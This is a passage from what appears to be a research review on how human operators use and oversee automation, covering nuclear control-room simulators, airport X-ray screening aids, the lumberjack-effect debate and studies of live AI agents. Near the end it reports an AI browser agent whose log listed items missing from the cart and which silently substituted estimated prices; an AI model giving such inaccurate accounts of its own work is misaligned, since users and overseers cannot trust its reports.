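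This matters for experiments that change how fast people work. Drzakowski's detector took five seconds, and participants lost points as time passed. Both could affect accuracy more in a student who tends to rush than in an officer with a settled routine. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with an aid.

### Students and reactor operators in Rancor

Nuclear researchers have compared students with professionals on a larger scale, because professionals are harder for them to recruit. Ulrich (2022), in *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*, explains that full-scope simulators are expensive and licensed operators are busy running their plants. Ulrich and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory therefore built Rancor, a simplified nuclear plant simulator that one person can run on a laptop. Its screen shows alarms and main readings, a diagram of the pipes and pumps, and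 a panel of buttons and sliders.

*A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 nuclear engineering students with 20 professionals from Korean plants. Each person worked through six scenarios, such as starting up the reactor or dealing with a failed pump. The researchers used video and computer logs to check each action against written procedures, and counted an error even if the person later corrected it. They compared the results with records of operators in full-scope simulators.

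Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) add results from the Compact Nuclear Simulator in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*. This simulator is more complicated than Rancor but still much simpler than a control room. In the table, an omission is a step that someone left out, and a commission is something they did wrong.

| | Opportunities for error | Errors | Error rate | Omissions | Commissions |
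|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Rancor | 8,307 | 78 | 0.94% | 4 | 74 |
| Operators, Rancor | 8,368 | 54 | 0.65% | 16 | 38 |
| Students, Compact Nuclear Simulator | 9,048 | 86 | 0.95% | 27 | 59 |
| Operators, Compact Nuclear Simulator | 9,360 | 28 | 0.30% | 13 | 15 |
| Operators, full-scope simulators | 31,962 | 189 | 0.59% | 131 | 58 |

Students' error rate was about one and a half times the operators' in Rancor and about three times theirs in the more complicated simulator. The gap widened because the operators did much better in the complicated simulator than in Rancor, while the students did no worse. The more detailed plant perhaps gave the operators more chance to use what they knew. The two simulators also had different scenarios, so complexity may not be the only reason for the wider gap, but it is risky to assume that students always make, for example, 50% more errors.

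In the Compact Nuclear Simulator, participants sometimes had to work out the overall state of the plant. Students got this wrong in 9 of 30 attempts, and operators in none of 30. Rancor's procedures do not include this task, which is the one students are worst at, and this is partly why students look more like operators in Rancor.

The type of simulator also affected the type of error. In full-scope simulators, operators mostly skipped steps, while in Rancor both students and operators mostly performed steps incorrectly. A common mistake was moving to the next step too soon, for example before the reactor had reached the required 20%. Park and colleagues suggest that a simpler plant gives people less to forget and may encourage them to break rules. Replacing students with professionals would not help a researcher study why operators skip steps, because professionals in Rancor rarely skip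 them either.

Ulrich concludes that Rancor overestimates human error. On the eleven kinds of task found in both sets of data, operators' error rate was 0.62% in Rancor and 0.41% in full-scope simulators. The gap was widest on tasks that need continual adjustment, where operators made 15 errors in 43 opportunities in Rancor and 29 in 556 in full-scope simulators. Operators' overall error rates were closer, at 0.65% in Rancor and 0.59% in full-scope simulators, but the full-scope records include kinds of task that do not exist in Rancor.

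Students can still be good at finding faults in a display. Ulrich describes a control screen for diverting steam from a nuclear plant to a nearby factory. Licensed operators tried an early version, and students then ran the same scenarios in a modified Rancor. Both groups reported similar usability problems. The designers fixed these before testing the screen with operators again in a full-scope simulator, so the operators could concentrate on running the plant. Students could not have judged how diverting the steam would affect the plant, and Ulrich still regards full-scope simulators as the gold standard.

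### From novices to a full-scope control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has to judge whether new control rooms are safe, took another approach. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers simplified the control panels so that university students could use them. They chose tasks that needed only skill and rule-following, because students lacked the knowledge to diagnose problems in a plant.

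An experimenter playing the senior operator instructed the students to do three kinds of task. Checking meant confirming once that a device was in the right state, detection meant watching an instrument for changes, and response implementation meant opening or shutting something. Detection produced the highest workload in every session. The researchers then tested former operators on the original, more complicated panels and found similar trends.

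*Novices as models of expert operators* calls this principle "equal but different" and concludes that students can stand in for experts in research on workload. That conclusion is reasonable, but the study cannot show that students and operators behave alike, because the students used easier panels, which may have made up for their inexperience. The Rancor experiment, in which both groups used the same simulator, is a better test of whether they do.

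In *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) next tested 48 former operators during a simulated loss of all alternating-current power. Nine pairs used touchscreens that showed parts of a control room. Fifteen pairs used a full-scope simulator from a decommissioned plant, where they walked between panels and turned real switches. An experimenter again played the senior operator.

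Operators rated their workload higher in the full-scope simulator for all three kinds of task. Their brain activity also changed more from its resting level there, but the pattern across tasks was similar in both settings. Detection was the most demanding task on the touchscreens and for one of the two operators in the full-scope simulator. It was not the most demanding for the other operator, who looked after the equipment outside the reactor, but only one of that operator's 39 steps involved detection, so this result is weak evidence. Operators were more frustrated with the touchscreens (35 out of 100, against 18) and asked for instructions to be repeated about three times as often.

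These results resemble the relative validity sought in driving simulators. In the simpler simulator, the tasks mostly ranked in the right order of difficulty, but the amount of workload was wrong. The two groups also had different procedures, and the people in the full-scope simulator were nearly ten years older on average, which weakens the comparison further. Operators' performance was hard to record in the old simulator, so Hughes and colleagues measured how well they communicated instead. The programme therefore provides better evidence about how hard people find a task than about what they do when automation fails.

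The programme later studied automation itself. *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind sometimes sped up responses but increased workload in some scenarios, particularly on simpler tasks. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two. People's trust in machines before the session predicted how they used and judged the automation, which fits Drzakowski's finding that initial trust predicted use of the weapon detector.

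### How a session differs from a shift

The second problem is how closely the task resembles the job, which would matter even if students matched screeners perfectly. The table compares two versions of the X-ray task with a checkpoint.

| | Drzakowski | Chavaillaz and colleagues | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a target | 30% | 50% | Very few, apart from test images |
| Time | One 20-minute session | About an hour, including a pre-test | Repeated spells over a shift |
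| Feedback | After every bag | None in the main test | After a hand search, but rarely after a miss |
| Other people | None | None | Colleagues and waiting passengers |
| Images | Cut-and-pasted X-rays | Grey X-rays | Colours that indicate materials |
| Result of a miss | Loss of 100 points | No set penalty | Usually nothing visible, possibly a disaster |

European rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection before they do something else for at least ten, so Drzakowski's session was about as long as one real spell. But screeners return for more spells, day after day, and a single session cannot show whether people who have used a detector for months still check it.

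Feedback at a checkpoint is also one-sided. Screeners may learn that an alarm was false when a colleague searches the bag and finds only a hairdryer, but they usually don't find out about the aid's misses. After a few months, they could reasonably come to distrust the aid's alarms but trust it when it raises none. Drzakowski's students saw both kinds of error straight away, so their trust was more likely to match the detector's real performance.

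At a checkpoint, a needless search also makes a colleague unpack the bag while its owner watches and the queue grows. Drzakowski's point penalties capture some of this burden but not the embarrassment of stopping one innocent family after another. An experimenter could add a second participant who has to search the flagged bags and see whether the first becomes more reluctant to follow the aid's alarms.

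### When targets are rare

Researchers have studied the difference in prevalence most. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Later work traced the effect mainly to a stricter criterion, and people who rarely see a target also give up searching sooner. This need not be carelessness. Under Drzakowski's points, the best threshold likelihood ratio was 0.58 when 30% of bags contained a weapon. If only 1% did, the same formula would give:

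β = (0.99 / 0.01) × (50 / 200) = 24.75

The criterion that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of β is c = ln β / d′. For someone with a d′ of 2.3, about the same as the certified screeners, c would rise from −0.23 at 30% prevalence to 1.40 at 1% prevalence, and the share of weapons missed would rise from 8% to 60%. That person would maximize their score in both cases. An airport would not accept this, because a missed weapon is far worse for it than the points reflect. So an experimenter who makes weapons rare also has to reconsider the penalty for missing one.

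Professional training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new American officers as part of their final evaluation, when they had good reason to try hard. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags did and the officers got full feedback. The last block was like the first three.

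The officers found more threats when threats were common. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, which suggests that a short burst of frequent targets with feedback might help screeners at work. The second result is less certain because everyone did the blocks in the same order, so some of the improvement could be practice, and because prevalence and feedback changed together. The officers were also new, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in screeners with years of experience at a checkpoint.

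The important question for experiments on automation is whether rare targets change the effect of an aid. The baggage experiments by Boskemper and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because people used an aid about equally inefficiently when the researchers changed how common targets were. Professionals underuse aids too, as Hügli and colleagues found when professional screeners dismissed many correct alarms. But targets were still far more common in these experiments than at a checkpoint. Nearly all of an aid's alarms at a checkpoint would be false, so the reactions of students who have seen mostly correct alarms are a poor guide to how screeners will react.

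### Fictional weapons in real bags

Threat image projection avoids much of this problem. While a screener is working, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the weapon was fictional if they reported it, or that they missed one if they cleared the bag. Airports use the system to keep screeners alert and to test them, and its records show how often screeners find the weapons.

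Inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images at real checkpoints comes close to a field experiment. The screener is a professional working an ordinary shift with a real queue, and the right answer is known because the software inserted the weapon. Neither laboratory studies nor ordinary field studies offer that combination. An airport could switch an automated aid on and off for randomly chosen periods and compare the share of fictional weapons that screeners found.

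To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 80% to 85%, an experiment would need about 900 fictional weapons with the aid and 900 without it. At a checkpoint where the software put one in every hundred bags, that would mean about 180,000 bags, which a busy airport could manage. A laboratory with weapons in 30% of its images would need only 6,000 images. Both totals are too low if some screeners are much better than others, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

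The method also changes the behavior it measures. Fictional weapons are far more common than real ones, and screeners are told when they miss one, which would not happen with a real weapon. Screeners know that the system exists, so they may treat a suspicious shape as a probable test. The records are also much better for hits than for false alarms, because when a screener stops a bag without a fictional weapon in it, someone has to search it by hand to find out whether the screener was wrong.

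A further difficulty is that an explosives detector measures the material in the bag, so it will not react to a projected bomb, which is only a picture. The experimenters would have to script the alarms for fictional bombs, as they do in a microworld, while the detector's alarms on the rest of the luggage stayed real. A program that looks for the shapes of guns and knives in the image would be easier to test, because it could examine the same altered picture as the screener.

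## Whether the findings hold in complex workplaces

Designers of control rooms and cockpits would like a general rule for how much of a job to automate. Laboratory experiments have produced one, called the lumberjack effect after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Under this rule, more automation improves people's performance and lightens their workload while it works, but leaves them worse off when it fails. Most of the evidence comes from students doing fairly simple tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the rule also holds for professionals in complex workplaces, and they now also disagree about whether automation failures in the laboratory resemble real ones.

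### The lumberjack effect

The rule concerns the degree of automation, or how much of a task the automation takes over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* distinguishes four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and acting on it. The degree is higher if the automation does more of the work at a given stage or takes over a later stage. In baggage screening, a program that sharpens the X-ray image has a low degree of automation, one that recommends searching the bag has a higher degree, and a machine that diverts the bag by itself has the highest of the three.

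Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), give the example of a navigation aid for surgeons. While it works, the more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate. If it fails, surgeons who used that version should do worse than those who used a less automated one. The usual explanation is that people who leave more to the automation lose situation awareness, meaning they no longer know what is going on in the system they are meant to supervise.

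Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the rule in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies. They found 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation, measured performance while the automation worked, and also measured situation awareness or performance after the automation failed. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Wickens and colleagues, a group that includes three of these four researchers, concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

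Jamieson and Skraaning pursued this point in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Only four of the 18 studies had participants who were not students. The table gives the main-task scores for those four studies and for Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with nuclear operators. A score of 1 means performance improved with every increase in automation, and a score of 0 means there was no significant difference.

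| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Military staff planning drone routes | −0.82 | No score |
| Military staff doing a futuristic task | 0 | No score |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No score |
| Nuclear operators | 0 | No score |

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the rule in complex work. The table supports that conclusion, but it also contains almost no evidence against the rule. Only the study of controllers includes a score for performance on the main task after a failure, which is the part of the rule that worries designers.

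The scoring method also makes small studies look like evidence of no effect. For each study, the meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the results, treating any two results that did not differ significantly as a tie. A study would score −0.82 if people did significantly better with the lowest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, and those two tied. If no differences were significant, all the results tied and the study scored 0, even if all the averages differed in the direction the rule predicts.

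Mica Endsley, who developed a widely used test of situation awareness, looked at the averages in three of these studies and found that most differed in the direction the rule predicts. The drone study had only six participants, and the futuristic task had three for each degree of automation. The 20 controllers did better with the aid when it worked (p = 0.01), which is hard to reconcile with their score of 0 in the table. They tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than with none (p = 0.14). None of the trends towards worse performance was statistically significant, so these trends can't establish the rule, but it would be a mistake to count them as failures to find it.

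### A stuck valve in a simulated nuclear plant

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the rule with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden research laboratory in Norway. It was originally run to study computerised procedures, which guide operators through the steps of a job and can carry out some of them. Eight crews of three worked with four versions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

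Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes. The crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves they controlled had closed. One relief valve stayed open, and the crew was supposed to notice this and shut a block valve, a second valve in the same line.

The experimenters then introduced a disturbance, such as a steam leak or the loss of a condenser pump, which activated the relief system. If the crew did not shut the block valve quickly, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall rapidly. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, the relief system opened again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once more. The scenario had four variants, with different valves and disturbances, which the experimenters assigned at random to the four versions of the procedures.

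The degree of automation did not significantly affect crews' response times, task performance or perceived workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, gives more of the statistics. The overall difference in awareness between the four versions was borderline (p = 0.05), but a test for a steady upward trend gave a clearer result (p = 0.01). Operators also found the more automated versions harder to work with and felt more "out of the loop", or out of touch with the process. These ratings differed between versions more clearly than awareness did. After allowing for differences between operators, the version in use explained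 about 20% of the variation in out-of-the-loop ratings, while the same calculation gives about 11% for awareness.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues' main objection is that the valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself, such as recommending a wrong step or not reporting a fault. A more automated aid that still works might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. If so, the experiment would show no harm from automation even if the lumberjack effect were real.

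Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the procedures could not continue past the stuck valve because the conditions for the next step had not been met. For the crew, the automation had stopped doing its job. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about pilots, who regard any loss of support as an automation failure, whichever part is broken. Endsley also accepted the stuck valve as a realistic automation failure, although she defended the rule on other grounds.

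The stuck valve seems to count as a failure in the everyday sense, but it is a mild test of the rule, because a procedure that halts at the step it cannot complete gives the crew a strong clue about where to look. The experiment did not include a procedure that wrongly reported all the valves closed. That failure would give no such clue, and crews who had left the checking to the procedure might then be in serious trouble.

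Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table also weakens their case. It lists the nuclear operators' result under routine performance and has no score for performance after a failure. In their 2020 article, they treated the same experiment as a test of performance after a failure and wrote that it had no measure of routine performance. They may have thought harder about it by then, but the change suggests that it was not obvious what had failed.

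### Gains that nobody measured

The missing measure of routine performance matters because the rule describes a trade-off. Suppose a more automated procedure saves a crew four minutes whenever it works and costs them 36 minutes whenever it fails. If it fails on a share f of occasions, the crew breaks even when

4 × (1 − f) = 36 × f

which gives f = 0.1. The extra automation saves time if it fails on fewer than one occasion in ten. These numbers are invented, and at a nuclear plant a delay during an emergency would matter far more than minutes saved on a routine test. But a designer needs both quantities to make the decision, and the experiment could estimate only one.

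According to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, people in an earlier experiment in a French simulator carried out routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and automation had no effect on their performance after a failure, their awareness or their workload. This suggests that designers could gain efficiency without a drawback, but the reported statistics fit a sample of only about six people. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures.

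### What the crews knew

The finding that awareness improved depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated from 1 to 6 how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored whether these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a relief valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

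Endsley added that operators answered at the end, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. A crew that took ten minutes to find the stuck valve could score as well as one that spotted it immediately. Common tests of awareness avoid this by freezing the simulator and asking about the current state of the plant.

Skraaning and Jamieson defended the questionnaire as a practical compromise, because freezing the simulator interrupts the work and the laboratory's earlier method, which tracked where operators looked, took too long to score. They added that the valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall a single, much earlier event. These are good reasons for using the questionnaire, but they do not show that it measures whether operators knew the state of the plant when they had to act. The improvement in scores is therefore weak evidence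 that automation made crews more aware.

The awareness results may also be less certain than they look. The analysis appears to treat about 22 operators as separate cases, although operators in the same crew went through the same events and talked to each other. If one crew member worked out that the valve was stuck and told the others, all three questionnaires would reflect that one person's discovery.

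### Too few crews or too small an effect?

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference in performance after the failure. With eight crews, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The comparison could miss a smaller difference that could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

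Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that this might be a weakness and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of finding an effect, but they again found none (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). This is their best answer to the critics, but the 94% depends on the assumed size of the effect, so a smaller trade-off could still exist. The extra data also don't address the objection that the automation may not have failed in the right way.

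Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation in air traffic control and defence, suggested using Bayesian statistics. An ordinary significance test cannot provide evidence that an effect is absent, but a Bayes factor can, because it compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect. It could therefore show whether the nuclear data are evidence against a trade-off or are uninformative. Skraaning and Jamieson were wary, because the result depends partly on what researchers assume beforehand.

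Another problem is that every crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so Endsley argued that it could have surprised them only once. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that not all crews learned the solution, and that even those who did sometimes applied it late. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but a crew can expect a valve to stick and still struggle with the consequences. The cleanest test of surprise would use only each crew's first scenario, but that would leave about two crews for each version of the procedures.

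The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. Loft agreed, because experienced operators may recognise that they would struggle if something unexpected happened, even if they coped during the study. Skraaning and Jamieson warned that the ratings could reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation. Both readings are possible. An operator's feeling of being out of touch with the plant is useful information about the design, but it does not show that the operator would respond more slowly to a failure.

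The nuclear experiment is good evidence that more automation does not always lead to a large loss of performance when something breaks. But it did not test a misleading aid or measure the routine benefit, so it is not good evidence that the lumberjack effect disappears in complex work. Wickens and colleagues show that this stronger conclusion goes too far, but they do not show that the effect holds for nuclear crews, and they say that question is still open.

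### Accidents as evidence

Endsley's broader defence of the rule relied on evidence from accidents. She classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents from Gawron's review and judged that 58% involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. Pilots were confused about what the automation was doing in 27% of cases and had trouble directing it in 36%, with some cases in more than one group. These cases involved trained crews in real aircraft, so artificial tasks can't explain them.

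These accidents show that automation can leave professionals in serious difficulty. They are much weaker evidence for a trade-off, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which crews handled the same failures safely and cannot show how the same crews would have done with less automation. To test for the trade-off, a researcher would need to know how often crews recovered from comparable failures in more and less automated aircraft.

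Endsley also argued that the rule is about probabilities, so a few studies that find no effect do not refute it. Whether automation does harm depends on factors such as competing tasks, training and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. She suggested that the nuclear crews may have been protected because they had a clear display and little else to do. Skraaning and Jamieson disagreed that the crews had little else to do, since they were dealing with several developing problems at once. They also argued that the lumberjack model predicts harm from automation in general, and that its defenders should revise the model instead of adding conditions whenever an experiment fails to support it.

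Endsley's conditions are plausible, and in their cockpit experiments Parasuraman and colleagues found poor monitoring only when people had other tasks. But if the harm appears only under certain conditions, a designer cannot predict it from the degree of automation alone. The designer also has to know how busy the operators will be and what they will be able to see.

### Can a workplace have a degree of automation?

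It may not be possible to say how automated a real workplace is. In a microworld, the experimenter can give one group an aid that recommends actions and another group an aid that carries them out. But a nuclear plant has many automatic devices working at once. Some block unsafe actions, others regulate temperature or pressure, and others start groups of pumps in sequence.

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe an attempt to measure the degree of automation in six scenarios from a 1998 experiment. A team of experts had already classified each scenario as high or low in automation. The researchers tried to check this classification by counting how many devices were active and for how long, and subtracting the work operators did by hand. Depending on the formula, almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, and none of the formulas matched the experts' judgement.

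Airlines have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which don't form a single scale from less to more automation. The airlines eventually dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination.

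The laboratory findings can still be valid. An experimenter can directly compare two designs that differ only in whether a computer recommends an action or carries it out. The result is harder to apply to a choice between two whole control rooms, each more automated than the other in some respects.

### The kinds of failure that experiments leave out

The dispute over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to examine what researchers mean by a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that some definitions are too narrow because they count only a breakdown of the aid itself, and others are so broad that they include any misunderstanding about automation. They propose a taxonomy with three kinds of automation failure and a separate category for human and organisational mistakes.

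| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | One automatic function breaks down | A controller loses power |
| Systemic failure | Parts of the system work badly together | A faulty sensor misleads a working program |
| Breakdown of interaction | The design does not suit the people using it | The automation changes mode without making this clear |
| Human or organisational mistake | People use or manage the automation badly | An operator switches it off by accident |

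The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of systemic failure. Its MCAS program was meant to push the nose down if the aircraft was close to stalling. As van Paassen and colleagues explain, MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were in, and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It then adjusted the tail to push the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as those conditions lasted.

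On two flights that ended in fatal crashes, one by Lion Air and one by Ethiopian Airlines, a faulty sensor reported a dangerously high angle from the start. MCAS followed its programmed rules, so under the narrow definition it did not fail, even though it was forcing a normally climbing aircraft towards the ground. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the problem and follow a checklist, but the faulty sensor also set off many other warnings, which the pilots were busy trying to understand.

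A scripted aid that gives random wrong verdicts on separate X-ray images leaves out two features of this failure. First, a person could in principle have diagnosed it. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that someone who saw a stall reading while the aircraft climbed and gained speed normally would suspect the sensor. Second, a single fault can disrupt several instruments at once, so people lose the information they need to check the automation just when it goes wrong.

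To examine how far research on automated driving has the same limitation, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies and sorted 93 failure events into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. They counted 82 cases in which the automation behaved in an unexpected or hidden way, 22 in which the driver had to take over after what could have been an elementary failure, and only two systemic failures. Some cases fit more than one category, so the counts total more than 93. These counts correct Skraaning and Jamieson's impression that researchers study almost nothing but sudden, unexplained breakdowns, but the review supports their larger complaint because most of the studies used similar situations in which the driver had to take over.

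Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks who decides where a case belongs in the taxonomy. If operators do not understand a system, an investigator could blame poor training, which falls under human and organisational mistakes, or a confusing display, which falls under breakdown of interaction. Chiou would allow several labels for one case, so that the people responsible for training and design have to solve it together. She doubts that the field needs such a classification to make progress, but thinks it could help people who test new systems decide what to look for.

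Endsley and Loft's more important objection for experimenters is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different categories of failure. If a screener reacts to a wrong verdict the same way whether a program or a sensor caused it, an experiment can safely ignore the cause. Skraaning and Jamieson admit that this evidence is missing and have begun simulator studies of systemic failures to look for it. For now, the taxonomy shows that experiments cover only part of the range of real failures, but not that covering more would change their results.

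### Errors that people can learn to predict

Loft gave a reason to expect different results in complex workplaces. In most experiments, including his own, researchers fix how many errors the aid will make and scatter them at random, so participants can learn how often the aid is wrong but not when. In aviation and defence, he has seen experienced people learn the conditions in which a system is unreliable and watch it more closely then.

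Skraaning and Jamieson agreed with him, and Jamieson acknowledged that some of his own experiments had the same limitation. This limitation affects how researchers should interpret disuse and misuse. If errors are random, a participant who sometimes follows the aid and sometimes ignores it looks inconsistent, but at work the same behaviour could be a sign of expertise.

A bag-screening microworld could test this with little extra equipment. Suppose half the bags contain a laptop. One group gets a detector that has trouble with dense electronics, so it is right on 95% of bags without a laptop but 65% of bags with one. Another group gets a detector that is right on 80% of both kinds of bag. Participants working alone are also right on 80% of both kinds. The table shows how often participants would be right if they used each detector in different ways.

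| What the participant does | Random errors | Errors tied to laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the detector | 80% | 80% |
| Never follows the detector | 80% | 80% |
| Follows it only on bags without a laptop | 80% | 87.5% |

The two detectors are equally accurate overall, so any standard description of their reliability would not distinguish them. Only the group whose detector makes predictable errors can gain by learning when to trust it. To find out whether participants learn this, the experimenter can compare how often they accept the detector's verdicts on bags with and without laptops. A single trust rating would probably miss this learning, because a participant might trust the detector completely with clothes and hardly at all with electronics.

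A second stage could test whether participants have learned what causes the detector's errors or only how often it is right on average. The experimenter might announce a flight full of business travellers and put laptops in 80% of the bags. The detector with predictable errors would then be right on only 71% of bags. Participants who have learned that laptops cause the errors should start overruling it more often straight away, while those who know only that it is usually right will need to see it fail first. A comparison group whose detector drops to 71% accuracy through random errors would show how quickly people react to the extra errors alone.

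Laptops can also hide weapons from people, so the experimenter would have to test the images beforehand and choose sets that people find equally difficult without help. Participants would also need feedback to discover the pattern. The experimenter could explain the pattern to some of them, but that might not be enough. When Chavaillaz and colleagues told students why their aid might mistake harmless objects for weapons, the students became slower without finding more weapons.

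The same microworld could include a systemic failure. Suppose that whenever the conveyor belt stops and reverses, the detector's verdicts slip by one bag, so each one appears with the next bag. The detector still analyses 85% of bags correctly. But if 30% of bags contain a weapon and the bags come in random order, the verdict on the screen is correct for only 56% of bags, and a bag with an alert is no more likely to contain a weapon than a bag without one. A careful screener could work out what has happened from alerts on nearly empty bags, or from a "SAFE" verdict on a bag with a gun in plain view.

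The experimenter could make the belt reverse only once, near the end of a long session. Loft also wants more experiments with rare failures, because people often miss the first failure and then become more alert. But with one failure per person, each participant provides only one yes-or-no result. If 30% of people notice the slipped verdicts with one display and 50% with another, an experiment would need about 93 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university can recruit 186 students for a bag-screening task in a few weeks, whereas the Halden experiment had eight crews.

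## Using real AI systems in place of scripted aids

An experimenter has to invent the weaknesses of a scripted detector, such as poor performance on laptops. A real AI model already has weaknesses, and they have causes that a person could learn. But with a real model, the experimenter loses control over when errors happen, and sometimes over what counts as an error.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a large technology company a live AI agent that carried out tasks by itself in a web browser. Each person ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, listing a cookery site's tuna appetisers, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetiser task in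 five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also consistently used the prices for visitors from outside Washington state, because the aquarium's site shows residents' prices only after they tick a box. On a children's museum site that listed every price on one page, it consistently used the residents' prices. A user who saw both results could work out that the agent tends to take the easiest path through a site, and could look for unticked boxes.

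In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items but the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log. This resembles the systemic failures that Skraaning and Jamieson describe.

The aquarium question had no single answer, unlike the question of whether a suitcase contains a gun. Prices varied from day to day, and of the participants who noticed, some wanted to use the average price, others the highest or the weekend price. The researchers therefore had to judge each result by what that participant had asked for.

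Real errors may also be too rare to study. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and each participant does six tasks. About 53% of participants would never encounter an error, and 36 participants would encounter only about 22 errors in total. The errors would also cluster on hard tasks and among people who gave vague instructions. If careful participants caught a larger share of their errors, that might be because their clear instructions had led to different errors.

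### When the model changes during a study

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how language models affect people's performance. One, who worked on cybersecurity, found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Another said reviewers may ask for results from a different model, which would mean recruiting a new group of participants.

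An update that reaches everyone at the same time does less damage. If the experimenter tests both groups throughout the study, the comparison between them is still fair, although the results now apply to a system that changed during the study. If one group finishes before the update and the other starts after it, nobody can separate the effect of the update from that of the treatment. Alternating the groups from day to day is an easy precaution.

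The experts also wanted developers to guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study and to label every version clearly. Even with a fixed version, one expert pointed out, the same people might perform differently six months later because they had become more familiar with language models.

The problem can arise within a single paper. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues followed their live study with two studies of recorded runs, one using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other using its later GPT-5. The share of errors participants caught in each study therefore depends on the model as well as the displays the researchers were testing.

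### Recorded answers and chosen errors

Experimenters can recover some control, at a price.

| Method | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Live session with full logs | Real errors, and the person's influence on them | Control over which errors each person meets |
| Recorded output | Real errors, identical for everyone | The chance to steer or question the system |
| Recorded output chosen for known errors | Enough errors to measure detection | The system's real error rate |
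| Planted errors | Knowledge of exactly what is wrong and where | Assurance that a real system would make these errors |

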